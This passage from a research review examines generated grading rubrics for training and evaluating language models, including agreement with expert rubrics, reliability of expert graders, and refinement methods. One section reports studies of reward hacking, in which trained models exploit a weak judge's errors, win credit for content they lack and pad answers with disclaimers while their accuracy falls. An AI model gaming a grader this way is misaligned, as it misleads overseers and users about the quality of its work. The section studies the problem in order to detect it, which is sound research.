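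Rubrics generated from a reference did 1.1 points better than the physicians' own, a lead too small to show that the generated rubrics were better. In another comparison in the same paper, what looks like the same kind of generated rubric scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%, so the results seem to vary by at least 1.3 points. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes it as a common assumption that the two kinds of rubric are about equally informative, and cites this work as support.

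The judge may also have made up for faults in the rubrics. In this comparison, it read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up points, so it could allow for a missing criterion or give little weight to a bad one. That might be why the choice of generator made little difference. Without reference answers, rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, and Qwen-7B's rubrics (31.9%) were almost as useful as o3-mini's (32.4%).

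Some generated rubrics contain bad criteria. One question in the science training set asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, presumably meaning emulsifiers. Its rubric gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers work, with an example. A response that points out the mistake might lose those points, while one that treats the term as real gets them.

Adding criteria about faults to avoid did not improve the trained model's score, which was 37.2% with or without them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because it is hard for a generator to predict which mistakes a model will make.

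### Larger gains from longer rubrics

Li and colleagues used the RubricHub pipeline to write new rubrics for the medical questions from Gunjal and colleagues' main training set. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on the new rubrics instead of the old ones raised its HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. The old rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question, far fewer than RubricHub's, so some of the gain may come from rewarding the model for covering more points.

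The full training process raised the same model's HealthBench score from 22.8 to 69.3, above GPT-5's 67.2. That process first trains the model on high-scoring responses from several models, but rubric rewards alone raised the score to 66.2. Shen and colleagues also report that training on their refined rubrics led to better results on HealthBench's hardest questions.

These results differ greatly from the 11% gain that Skalnes and colleagues found, but the two kinds of experiment started with answers of different quality. Qwen3-14B-Base had not yet been trained as a chatbot, so its answers lacked many basic things that any medical rubric would reward. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers already had most of them. Training also lets a model learn general habits, such as covering every part of a question, and write much longer answers, whereas the edits had to be as small as possible.

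The 14-billion-parameter model probably outscored GPT-5 on HealthBench because RubricHub and HealthBench reward similar habits, not because it gives better medical advice. But the model also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions graded without rubrics. The questions are multiple-choice, so a model can't earn points by being thorough. The fully trained model scored 58.5, compared with 38.8 for the base model and 51.1 for the official chat version in its non-thinking mode.

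### When the reward rises because the judge is wrong

A model's reward can rise because the model is learning what the judge mistakenly accepts, even if it isn't meeting more of the criteria. Researchers measure this by having stronger judges grade the same responses with the same rubric.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they checked whether GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all disagreed with the judge on each criterion it had newly marked as met. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

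In *MetaRubric* (2026), the training reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell, partly because responses got credit for content they didn't contain. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) runs a similar check every 20 steps, using a stronger judge from a different model family to grade responses to unfamiliar kinds of question. These checks help decide when to stop training, but they can't reveal a bad criterion, because the stronger judges apply it too.

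GPT-4o-mini was also the training judge for Gunjal and colleagues, and it graded their main tests, so their models may have learned to write responses that this particular judge scores highly. The medical run with GPT-4o-mini by Mahmoud and colleagues is partly reassuring, because a different judge, GPT-4.1, graded it on HealthBench. The score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293, then slipped to 0.277 as training continued. The model therefore made real progress on the physicians' criteria, though it didn't keep all of it.

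### Better scores, more mistakes

With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.316 and stayed close to its peak, so training succeeded by the standard of expert rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three-model panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the RubricHub medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it had no rubric.

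The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without a rubric. The table shows how the average ratings changed after training.

| Quality | RubricHub medical questions | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

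This may be because the rubrics mostly reward adding content. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 RubricHub criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight goes to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 8.6% goes to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria the trained model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that reward containing something, and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those about avoiding something. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

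A longer answer has more room for mistakes. For the same question, answers that met more of the "contains something" criteria tended to have more incorrect claims, but not a higher proportion of them. A patient would get more correct information and more false information. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the false claims are, which a count doesn't show.

The ratings without a rubric aren't a neutral standard either. They come from models prompted to pay special attention to false claims and to mark down a response that lists many items but gets several wrong. The models also had to rate conciseness, one of five qualities, before giving an overall score. These instructions likely lowered the scores of long, thorough answers. On HealthBench questions, the overall decline was only a quarter of a point. Physicians comparing the answers without a rubric would provide better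 evidence.

The physicians' rubrics may have the opposite bias. About 76% of HealthBench's weight also rewards answers for including something. A model trained on RubricHub can raise its HealthBench score by including more, even if a doctor would find its answers harder to use and less accurate. Higher scores on expert rubrics are therefore good evidence that the training carried over to what those rubrics measure, but weaker evidence that the answers improved.

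Another limit is that the study trained only one model per setting, so chance could have affected any one run. The link between the balance of the criteria and the extra mistakes is also only a correlation. Training with more weight on errors would test whether the balance causes the mistakes. The decline was much smaller in science, where the run with the stronger judge lost only about 0.3 points overall.

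### When people judged the trained models

The best evidence from human experts comes from Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. For each published paper, Llama 4 Maverick extracted a research goal and a list of criteria for a good plan, and Claude Sonnet 4 kept the ten best. A copy of the untrained model judged the plans, giving credit for a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. The final plan could be at most 750 words, so the model could not earn points through length alone.

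Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is more thorough and robust? | 72.5% |
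| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model 31 times and the original twice. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. Much longer plans can't explain the preference, since the length limit applied to both models. The experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. They predicted which plans would work but didn't carry them out.

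This result is much better than the medical one, and several differences could explain it. The generator had the finished paper, the guidelines let the judge penalise flaws, and the length limit discouraged padding. Goel and colleagues also used the model from step 100, because after about step 120 the training score kept rising while Claude Sonnet 4's scores began to diverge from it.

A smaller human comparison was less conclusive. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) used generated rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports. In a blind comparison with DR Tulu-8B on 30 pairs of reports, the model won 12, tied 10 and lost 8. Coin tosses would produce at least 12 wins in the 20 untied pairs about a quarter of the time. DR Tulu-8B was also trained with rubrics, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether training on them helps.

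The lower feasibility of the research plans also shows why a sound criterion isn't enough. One of the seven guidelines required plans to be efficient in cost and effort. The training judge rated the plans as more efficient as training went on, but Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less efficient, and the human experts also found the trained model's plans needlessly complicated.

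## How reliable is the human standard?

Most of the tests so far treat an expert rubric, or an expert's preference, as the right answer. But experts forget things, disagree and make mistakes, so a difference between a generated rubric and an expert one doesn't show which one is wrong.

### Approving a criterion and thinking of it

Experts can agree on whether a response meets a criterion, on whether a criterion belongs in the rubric, or on which criteria to write. High agreement on one doesn't guarantee high agreement on the others.

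Two physicians' rubrics can have low recall against each other even if both physicians would approve every criterion in both. Suppose there are 30 reasonable criteria for the labour question, and any physician would approve all of them. If two physicians each choose ten at random, their rubrics will share 10 × 10/30 criteria on average, or about three, so each will have an average recall of only 33% against the other.

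Now suppose five of the 30 are so obvious that everyone includes them. The physicians share those five and, on average, one of the others (5 × 5/25), so recall rises to 60%. A generator with 50% recall would have higher recall than a second physician in the first case and lower recall in the second.

The best evidence on approval comes from *PRBench*, the set of expert rubrics for finance and law. One expert wrote each rubric, and a second reviewed and edited it. Another expert, who hadn't written the task, then marked each finished criterion "agree" or "disagree" depending on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant. These final reviewers agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

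That is a high rate, but the rubrics average 17.6 criteria, so it still leaves about one disputed criterion per rubric. It also doesn't measure whether the rubrics are complete. The writers had instructions to cover every aspect of a perfect response, but the reviewers could only agree or disagree with the criteria they were given.

Approval rates may not distinguish expert criteria from generated ones very well either. In Nagar and colleagues' study of hospital decisions, doctors judged 89.1% of model-written criteria relevant. That is about 5 points below the rate for expert criteria, but the fields and questions differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much better experts are. Still, generated rubrics can evidently come close to expert ones on approval while missing much of what experts write.

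### Do experts write the same criteria?

No published study seems to have had several experts separately write rubrics for the same task and reported how much the rubrics overlap. Without that human baseline, we can't say how much of a generator's low recall comes from poor criteria and how much from normal variation between experts. The rubrics in such a study should be about the same length, because a longer list has more chances to match.

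The closest study is *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), which compared criteria from experts, lay users and language models in nutrition and mathematics teaching. The experts drew on their training to write criteria that went well beyond the prompt, especially before they had seen a response. This suggests that experts add something, but the study did not compare individual experts with each other.

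*The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, offers a loose analogy. Two researchers read 98 pairs of written judgments and noted which of six criteria each one used. They agreed only moderately on which criteria were present, but when both noticed the same criterion, they almost always agreed on whether the judgment was praise or criticism (weighted kappa 0.88 to 0.96). They were finding criteria in someone else's text rather than writing their own, but here too people agreed more about a given criterion than about which criteria to consider.

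Graders who share a model answer but not a rubric can still disagree widely. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviews an experiment in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts from a German mock law exam. The graders all had the model solution but were not told how many points each part was worth. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average. Some of that spread probably comes from different views about what matters, and some from different readings of the script.

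### How often experts reach the same verdict

Several benchmarks report how often experts agree when they use the same criteria. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, three experts graded each piece of work. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts judged items from rubrics for financial reports. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians graded a model's answers about laboratory reports. The table also includes the HealthBench verdicts that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed.

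| Source | Graders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Three experts | 99.8% of pairs of verdicts |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three physicians | Average kappa 0.81 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Three financial analysts | 81.1%, average kappa 0.62 |
| *PRBench* | Two experts in finance or law | Average kappa 0.59 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Usually two physicians | Unanimous in 77.5% of cases |

The experts who worked on *PRBench* approved nearly all the criteria but agreed much less about which responses met them. Agreement also varies with the kind of criterion. Zhao and colleagues found it lowest on whether an answer had applied medical evidence correctly to the patient, where individual physicians' kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69.

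Much of the 77.5% agreement between physicians on HealthBench could arise by chance. Physicians marked the criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians voting at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. The observed agreement is only a little over a third of the way from there to perfect agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite HealthBench's own paper, which puts agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, probably using a different measure.

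Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual pass rates, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Which criterion the physicians were applying explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed on responses that were clearly good or clearly bad, and split on the ones in between.

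Some of the disagreement is avoidable. The odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer test questions would help only modestly, because these categories explain about 3% of the variation.

### Are the points in the right places?

Experts may also misjudge how many points a criterion deserves. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert rubrics tended to give more points to criteria that a panel simulated by GPT-5.5 rated as less essential.

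Chance alone could explain why ten of the 48 rubrics had a negative correlation between points and the panel's votes. The average correlation was only 0.195, and a typical rubric had about 15 criteria. Even if the underlying correlation were 0.195 in every rubric, random variation among so few criteria would make about 11 of the 48 correlations negative. The weak average is therefore more informative than the number of negative results. A panel of real experts would be needed to find out whether the weights or the simulated votes are at fault.

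### Physicians' answers against deliberately bad ones

More surprisingly, HealthBench's own expert rubrics often fail to score a physician's answer above a deliberately bad one. Dhole and Agichtein devised this test, creating each bad answer by telling a model to satisfy an expert rubric for a different, randomly chosen question. When Skalnes and colleagues repeated the test, HealthBench's rubrics gave the physician's answer the higher score only about 60% of the time. Their sample had 92 questions with a physician's answer, so the margin of error is about 10 points either way.

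This could mean that the rubrics reward the wrong things. Most of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is for including content, so a long answer with some irrelevant material could outscore a short, sound one. But there are other possible explanations.

The bad answers may not have been very bad, because a capable model can follow an irrelevant rubric and still answer the question. When Skalnes and colleagues used the same method to degrade responses from several models, scores on the expert criteria typically fell by only about 10% for larger models and about 20% for smaller ones. The largest drop was 37%.

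The physicians' answers may also have been weak. They averaged just 0.366 on expert rubrics in Dhole and Agichtein's study. A doctor who replies briefly may leave out things that another doctor would put in a rubric. Skalnes and colleagues take the result as a reason to doubt that physicians' answers are a gold standard.

Finally, the scoring could have hidden real differences. Ties counted against the physician's answer because it had to score strictly higher. The test also ignored point values, so dangerous advice lowered a score no more than a minor omission did. Physicians who compared the pairs without a rubric could show whether the answers or the rubrics were the problem.

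### EvalGen and changing criteria

All these comparisons assume that experts have settled criteria to begin with. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people may not. They were testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests pass/fail criteria. The developer can edit or delete them, add others, and choose whether code or a language model should check each one.
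2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion.
3. While it does so, the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best fits those marks. A useful check fails outputs the developer called bad and passes those the developer called good.
5. A report card shows how well the checks match the marks, and the developer can start again with new criteria.

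Developers who don't want to begin with criteria can grade at least five outputs first.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a tool that chooses criteria without human input. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, the two tools did equally well, but EvalGen needed three checks and SPADE needed five. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and also graded the outputs, which may have favored EvalGen.

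The more important results came from nine practitioners who had built products on language models. They included software engineers, machine learning scientists, startup executives and consultants, all recruited on Twitter. Each had up to 40 minutes to write checks for a model that identified and described well-known people and organisations in tweets. They thought aloud as they worked.

Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that GPT-4's suggestions reflected the criteria they wanted. But five wanted to add criteria once they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they accepted those in which most items were proper nouns. Another participant couldn't decide whether the model should be allowed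 to turn "#Nike" into "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. The drift made the grades less reliable. One participant twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, even though they no longer thought it was bad.

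Participants in the study liked the suggested list and then found things missing from it, which illustrates that approval is weak evidence of completeness.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, since participants were adapting them to what the model produced. But the nine participants spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task, so some of the drift may have come from learning what the task involved. Experts who have graded similar work for years might change their minds less. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), teaching experts wrote criteria for a chatbot and made no major structural changes after using it.

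### Should experts see responses before they write criteria?

If people discover criteria by reading outputs, they will miss some if they have to write the rubric first. But seeing the test responses first can inflate the rubric's preference accuracy, as in the prime number example.

Fairness is another reason to fix criteria in advance. German law requires examiners to apply the same standards to every script, as Nagl explains. An examiner who becomes stricter halfway through a pile treats the first students differently from the last. But the law also supports revising the criteria, because an examiner can't mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong just because it takes a different approach from the model solution, and nobody can foresee every such solution.

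Nagl proposes keeping a single rubric with numbered versions and applying each correction to every script. This would work for model responses too. Experts could draft a rubric before seeing any responses, revise it after reading a practice set, and regrade everything with the final version. Researchers would then test that version on new responses.

Recording why a criterion changed would also help. Adding a check for an error nobody anticipated is usually an improvement. Relaxing "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns" is harder to assess, since it might correct an overly strict rule or lower the standard to suit a weak model. A developer could ask whether the relaxed rule would still seem right for a stronger model's outputs.

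### When experts' grades and preferences conflict

Even with a fixed expert rubric, experts may grade responses differently from how they would rank them directly. *JudgmentBench* tested this with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers under instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, such as analytical depth and precision. For each task, a lawyer either graded three answers with a rubric written by legal experts or compared the answers in pairs without a rubric.

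| | Rubric grades | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the higher level came out ahead (ties count as half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlations make the gap look bigger than it was for any one lawyer. Pooling averages out individual errors, and there were only three levels to rank, so a modest but consistent preference can produce a perfect order. A third of the individual comparisons still went against the intended order.

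The rubrics often didn't capture the differences between levels. In about three-quarters of the researchers' comparisons, answers from two levels earned the same points on the same criterion. The rubrics may have lacked criteria for qualities such as depth of analysis, which lawyers recognise but find hard to list, or the instructions may have changed things that mattered little for the task. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

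Length also complicates the result, because the better answers tended to be longer. The researchers brought lawyers back to judge 300 pairs after reversing which answer was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the advantage of direct comparison over chance was associated with length. If that share applies to the overall rate, the 66.9% falls to about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. This comparison isn't fair, since length may also have affected the rubric scores, and a thorough legal analysis often needs to be long. Even so, the lawyers' preferences aren't clearly a better standard than their rubric grades.

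Direct preferences are also noisy. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time (kappa = 0.43). They agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

### What an expert reference can establish

An expert rubric is most useful for finding omissions. If several experts separately write the same criterion and a generated rubric lacks it, the generated rubric very likely has a gap. If one expert's list lacks a generated criterion, that is much weaker evidence that the criterion does not belong.

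Researchers can test such a criterion by mixing it with the experts' own criteria, hiding who wrote each one, and having other experts review them all. For factual criteria, they can also check the source. Zhao and colleagues linked every criterion that makes a medical claim to a specific passage of evidence. A software agent checked whether the passage supported the claim and applied to the patient, and physicians reviewed its findings. Checking the evidence can show whether a dose is correct, but not whether the rubric needed a criterion about the dose or what else it should have covered.

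Using more experts makes the standard more reliable. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, but the average of all 17 reached 0.96. The average of three professors' grades would reach about 0.81 by the usual formula for averaging independent graders.

When experts disagree, researchers should publish the individual votes as well as the agreement rate. The study of research reports treats its 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for any model trained on the labels, and concludes that its generator, at 65.7%, is close to that limit. This conclusion is right if the experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. But if each expert makes occasional mistakes on every pair, a perfect model would match the majority vote about 92% of the time, and the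 generator could still improve a lot. With more than three votes on some pairs, researchers could tell which case is closer to the truth.

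## Which methods make generated rubrics more accurate?

Repeated refinement didn't improve results on the *RubricBench* pairs, probably because a model that revises its own rubric without new information has little basis for correcting it. More promising methods give the generator new information: responses from other models, a reference solution, evidence from an investigation, or a person's judgment. Several published tests of these methods aren't fully independent of the rubrics they assess.

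### Splitting criteria that are too easy to meet

A criterion that every response meets can't separate good responses from bad ones. Shen and colleagues built a method around this point, called Recursive Rubric Decomposition:

1. A generator reads the request and eight sample responses, then drafts a rubric.
2. If more than two of the responses meet a criterion, the generator splits it into narrower ones. For the walking tour, "suits elderly people" might become "avoids stairs" and "schedules regular rests".
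3. One filter discards criteria that favour a weak model's response (Llama 3 8B) over a strong model's (GPT-4o). Another discards criteria that overlap with existing ones.
4. The cycle repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20.
5. Criteria whose verdicts tend to move together get less weight.

The last step follows from a formula. Suppose a rubric has $m$ equally weighted criteria. Each favours the better response by $\mu$ on average, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the noise in any two criteria has correlation $\rho$. Then

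$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2} \times \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

The second fraction is the number of independent criteria that would give the same bound. If $\rho$ is 0.2, then 20 criteria are equivalent to 20/4.8, or about four, independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to fewer than five. The formula also assumes that $\mu$ is positive. A spurious criterion that favours the worse response can violate this assumption, so the method also needs a filter.

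| Rubric used by GPT-4o as judge | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written in one pass with the sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Recursive decomposition, adjusted weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

PPE is the better test of the two because it has about 10,200 human votes and the one-pass rubrics had made the judge slightly worse on it. The 6.6-point gain over no rubric is therefore good evidence that the extra steps help.

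The 17.7-point gain on JudgeBench depends heavily on which model wrote the sample responses. Half of the responses came from GPT-4o and half from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. Accuracy was 62.3% when all of them came from GPT-4o and 72.4% when all of them came from Gemini. JudgeBench's questions are difficult, so Gemini's responses may have helped mainly by showing the generator correct answers. A developer who wants to grade the strongest available model has no stronger model to supply the sample responses.

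Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter also has a weakness, because people may prefer the weaker model's response when it is shorter, more cautious, more open about uncertainty, or correctly refuses a request. They recommend turning the filter off in such cases or checking against several strong models. Splitting criteria too finely can also produce criteria that reflect quirks of the eight sample responses.

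Shen and colleagues also used the rubrics to train Qwen3-4B. Its reward rose by up to 160%, but the method's own rubrics determined that reward, so the increase is weak evidence of better quality. On BiGGen Bench, a separate benchmark with its own criteria for each task, the model's score rose from 77.9% to 82.8%, compared with 79.2% after training on one-pass rubrics. On the hardest HealthBench questions, it gained 12.5 points for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy.

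### Rubricon

*Rubricon* adopts the comparison between strong and weak models and adds a search for missing criteria. It starts with five responses from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama 3.1 8B. The "strong–weak edge" of a criterion is the share of GPT-5.1's responses that meet it minus the share of Llama's that do. If four of GPT-5.1's five responses and one of Llama's three meet a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47.

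The method has three stages:

1. **Select.** GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics, and the method keeps the one whose criteria have the highest average edge.
2. **Add.** The method looks for gaps in four ways. It takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts, and it checks that the rubric covers every requirement in the request. It then has a model write a weak response that the rubric might overlook, and finally one that tries to meet every criterion. A reviewer model looks for faults in the weak response and omissions in the other, without seeing the rubric.
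3. **Prune.** The method removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, and any that a model thinks a weak or evasive response could meet.

Suppose the rubric for the walking tour covers only landmarks, timing and food. The weak response might be a tour that meets all of those criteria but goes up 200 steps. The reviewer sees only the request and the tour, so it isn't distracted from the steps by the rubric. Another call to the model then turns the reviewer's complaint about the steps into a criterion.

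*Rubricon* tested the rubrics by ranking new responses from eight models, some newer than GPT-5.1, once with each task's generated rubric and once with its expert rubric. The table shows the average correlation between the two rankings across four benchmarks, which cover finance, law, medicine, consumer advice and other fields.

| After this step | Correlation with expert rubrics | Criteria per rubric |
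|---|---|---|
| One draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Criteria from rejected drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Check against the request | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Weak response | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Response that tries to meet every criterion | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |

A second round of adding and pruning raised the correlation to 0.428. Choosing the draft that discriminated best, reusing the rejected drafts, and rereading the request each made almost no difference. Most of the first round's gain came from the weak response and from pruning. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that a generator needs new material, such as a concrete bad answer.

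Recursive decomposition, run with the same generator and inputs, reached a correlation of 0.393, compared with 0.428 for *Rubricon*. An agent that could choose its own procedure averaged 0.318, worse than a single ordinary draft. *Rubricon*'s lead over recursive decomposition is fairly clear on the two largest of the four benchmarks, but one of the others has only 28 tasks. Even 0.428 is a modest correlation, and on the *RubricBench* preference pairs *Rubricon* led recursive decomposition by only about a point.

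In the training test, Qwen3.5-9B trained on 1,204 HealthBench questions and then answered 500 others. A judge graded its answers with the physicians' rubrics. The model scored 0.0315 (4.5%) higher when trained on *Rubricon*'s rubrics than on those from recursive decomposition (95% interval: 0.0207 to 0.0427). It also scored higher when two other judges graded the same answers. But the interval covers variation between questions, not between training runs. The experiment also didn't test training with single-draft rubrics or the physicians' own rubrics as the reward, so it doesn't show how much the whole procedure improves on simple generation.

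### Learning from where attempts differ

*Rubricon* asks a model to invent a response that exposes a gap in the rubric. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses real attempts at the task to find gaps instead. In its example, the task is to add a "Total" column to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. One attempt uses formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers, already calculated. A rubric that checks only the numbers gives both attempts full marks, but the pasted totals won't update when someone edits the data, which suggests that the rubric is missing a criterion.

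RubricCraft collects attempts, grades each one against a draft rubric and records the evidence for every verdict. An analyser model then looks for four problems: criteria that good attempts fail, differences between attempts that no criterion covers, criteria that give every attempt the same verdict, and criteria that a judge can't check. Another model repairs the rubric, and the system grades and analyses attempts again. Once the rubric passes, the system freezes it and grades every later model against that version. The system doesn't automatically remove a criterion that every attempt meets, because it may be a safety requirement.

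The researchers tested this on 259 tasks from SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark of business spreadsheet work. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 attempted each task. An output counted as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells it had to change matched the benchmark's reference workbook. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the 312 wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for naive rubrics, which the same model wrote from the task and the source workbook. RubricCraft's rubrics failed none of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's checker accepts, while the naive rubrics failed 2.6%.

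It would be easy to credit the repairs for this, but a further comparison on GPT-6 Astra's outputs points elsewhere.

| Rubric | Wrong outputs passed |
|---|---|
| Naive | 47.3% |
| RubricCraft's first draft, before any repair | 32.7% |
| Repaired using one model's attempt | 32.1% |
| Repaired using attempts from three model families | 40.6% |

The first draft was already about as good as the rubric repaired on one attempt. Its generator had a more carefully designed prompt than the naive one and was also given the differences between the source and reference workbooks, which amount to a worked solution. The test used the same reference workbook to determine which outputs were wrong, so it isn't independent of the method.

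The naive rubrics passed more wrong outputs than RubricCraft's even though they covered more of the required fixes (57% against 46%), so omissions don't explain the difference. But the naive rubrics were almost five times as long, and they contradicted 14.0% of the benchmark's key requirements and expected values, compared with 2.6% for RubricCraft's.

Attempts from three model families revealed different problems than a single attempt did. They led to repairs on 29 tasks, including 20 where the single attempt had revealed no problems. On 27 revised tasks with usable data, coverage of the required fixes rose from 38.5% to 48.6%, whereas repairs based on one attempt showed no such gain. Reviewer agents audited 19 of the 20 additional repairs and judged 11 improvements, four regressions and four neutral. They also judged the reference workbook wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks.

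This makes the 40.6% in the table hard to interpret. Some of the "wrong" outputs that the repaired rubrics accepted may have been right, because the repairs overrode a faulty reference. Others were real mistakes, and at least one repair changed a rubric to accept an error that all three models had made. The repaired rubrics also had to pass validation on the same outputs they later graded, and Hasanbeig and colleagues don't present the result as a gain on new data.

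### Why models can agree on a mistake

Agreement between models helps guard against careless errors. If three models each overlook 20% of the important requirements at random, all three will overlook the same requirement only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if three-quarters of each model's omissions come from a shared blind spot, such as taking every request at face value, all three will miss at least 15% of the requirements, and adding more models with the same blind spot won't lower that minimum. Correlated criteria have the same limit in Shen and colleagues' formula.

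Models from different families probably miss fewer of the same criteria, but they are trained on much of the same text and may have similar tendencies. A majority vote would also reject a correct criterion that only one model identified.

*DOGBENCH*, the software documentation benchmark, therefore requires evidence rather than a vote. When Liu and colleagues' system finds a difference between candidate documentation updates, the rubric's author has to go back to the evidence to decide whether that difference matters to a reader. The author also debates an auditor, a model from another family, and any disputed criterion is dropped unless the author can support it with specific evidence, such as a line of code, a test or a maintainer's comment.

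The debate over web addresses, mentioned earlier, shows the difference this makes. The author argued that the criterion deserved medium priority because most of the candidate updates had included the point. This argument relied on agreement among the candidates, which could all have included the point out of habit. The auditor replied that the original request and the tests concerned only local files, and that the author's scoring guide called an update "good" even if it failed this criterion. The author then conceded. One debate went on for 28 messages after the opening audit.

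Some of the resulting criteria caught mistakes in human-written documentation that the projects had accepted. In one case, the instructions stored a password-like credential in one part of a computing cluster and ran the program that needed it in another part, where the program couldn't read it. Anyone can check an error like that without trusting either model. But Liu and colleagues compared only the finished rubrics with the maintainers', so we can't tell from the high recall they report how much the debate contributed. Two models can also misread the same evidence, or fail to look for evidence that would correct them.

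### What happens when people edit the draft?

People can supply judgment that a group of models lacks. Retrieval does this indirectly by giving the generator rubrics that people wrote for other tasks. *From Cases to Criteria* reports that its retrieval method, RubricDuo, raised accuracy from 47.1% to 53.3% on 230 *RubricBench* pairs kept out of the retrieval collection, closing 22% of the gap to human rubrics. People can also contribute directly by editing the generated rubrics, and *Rubricon* recommends that experts always review its output.

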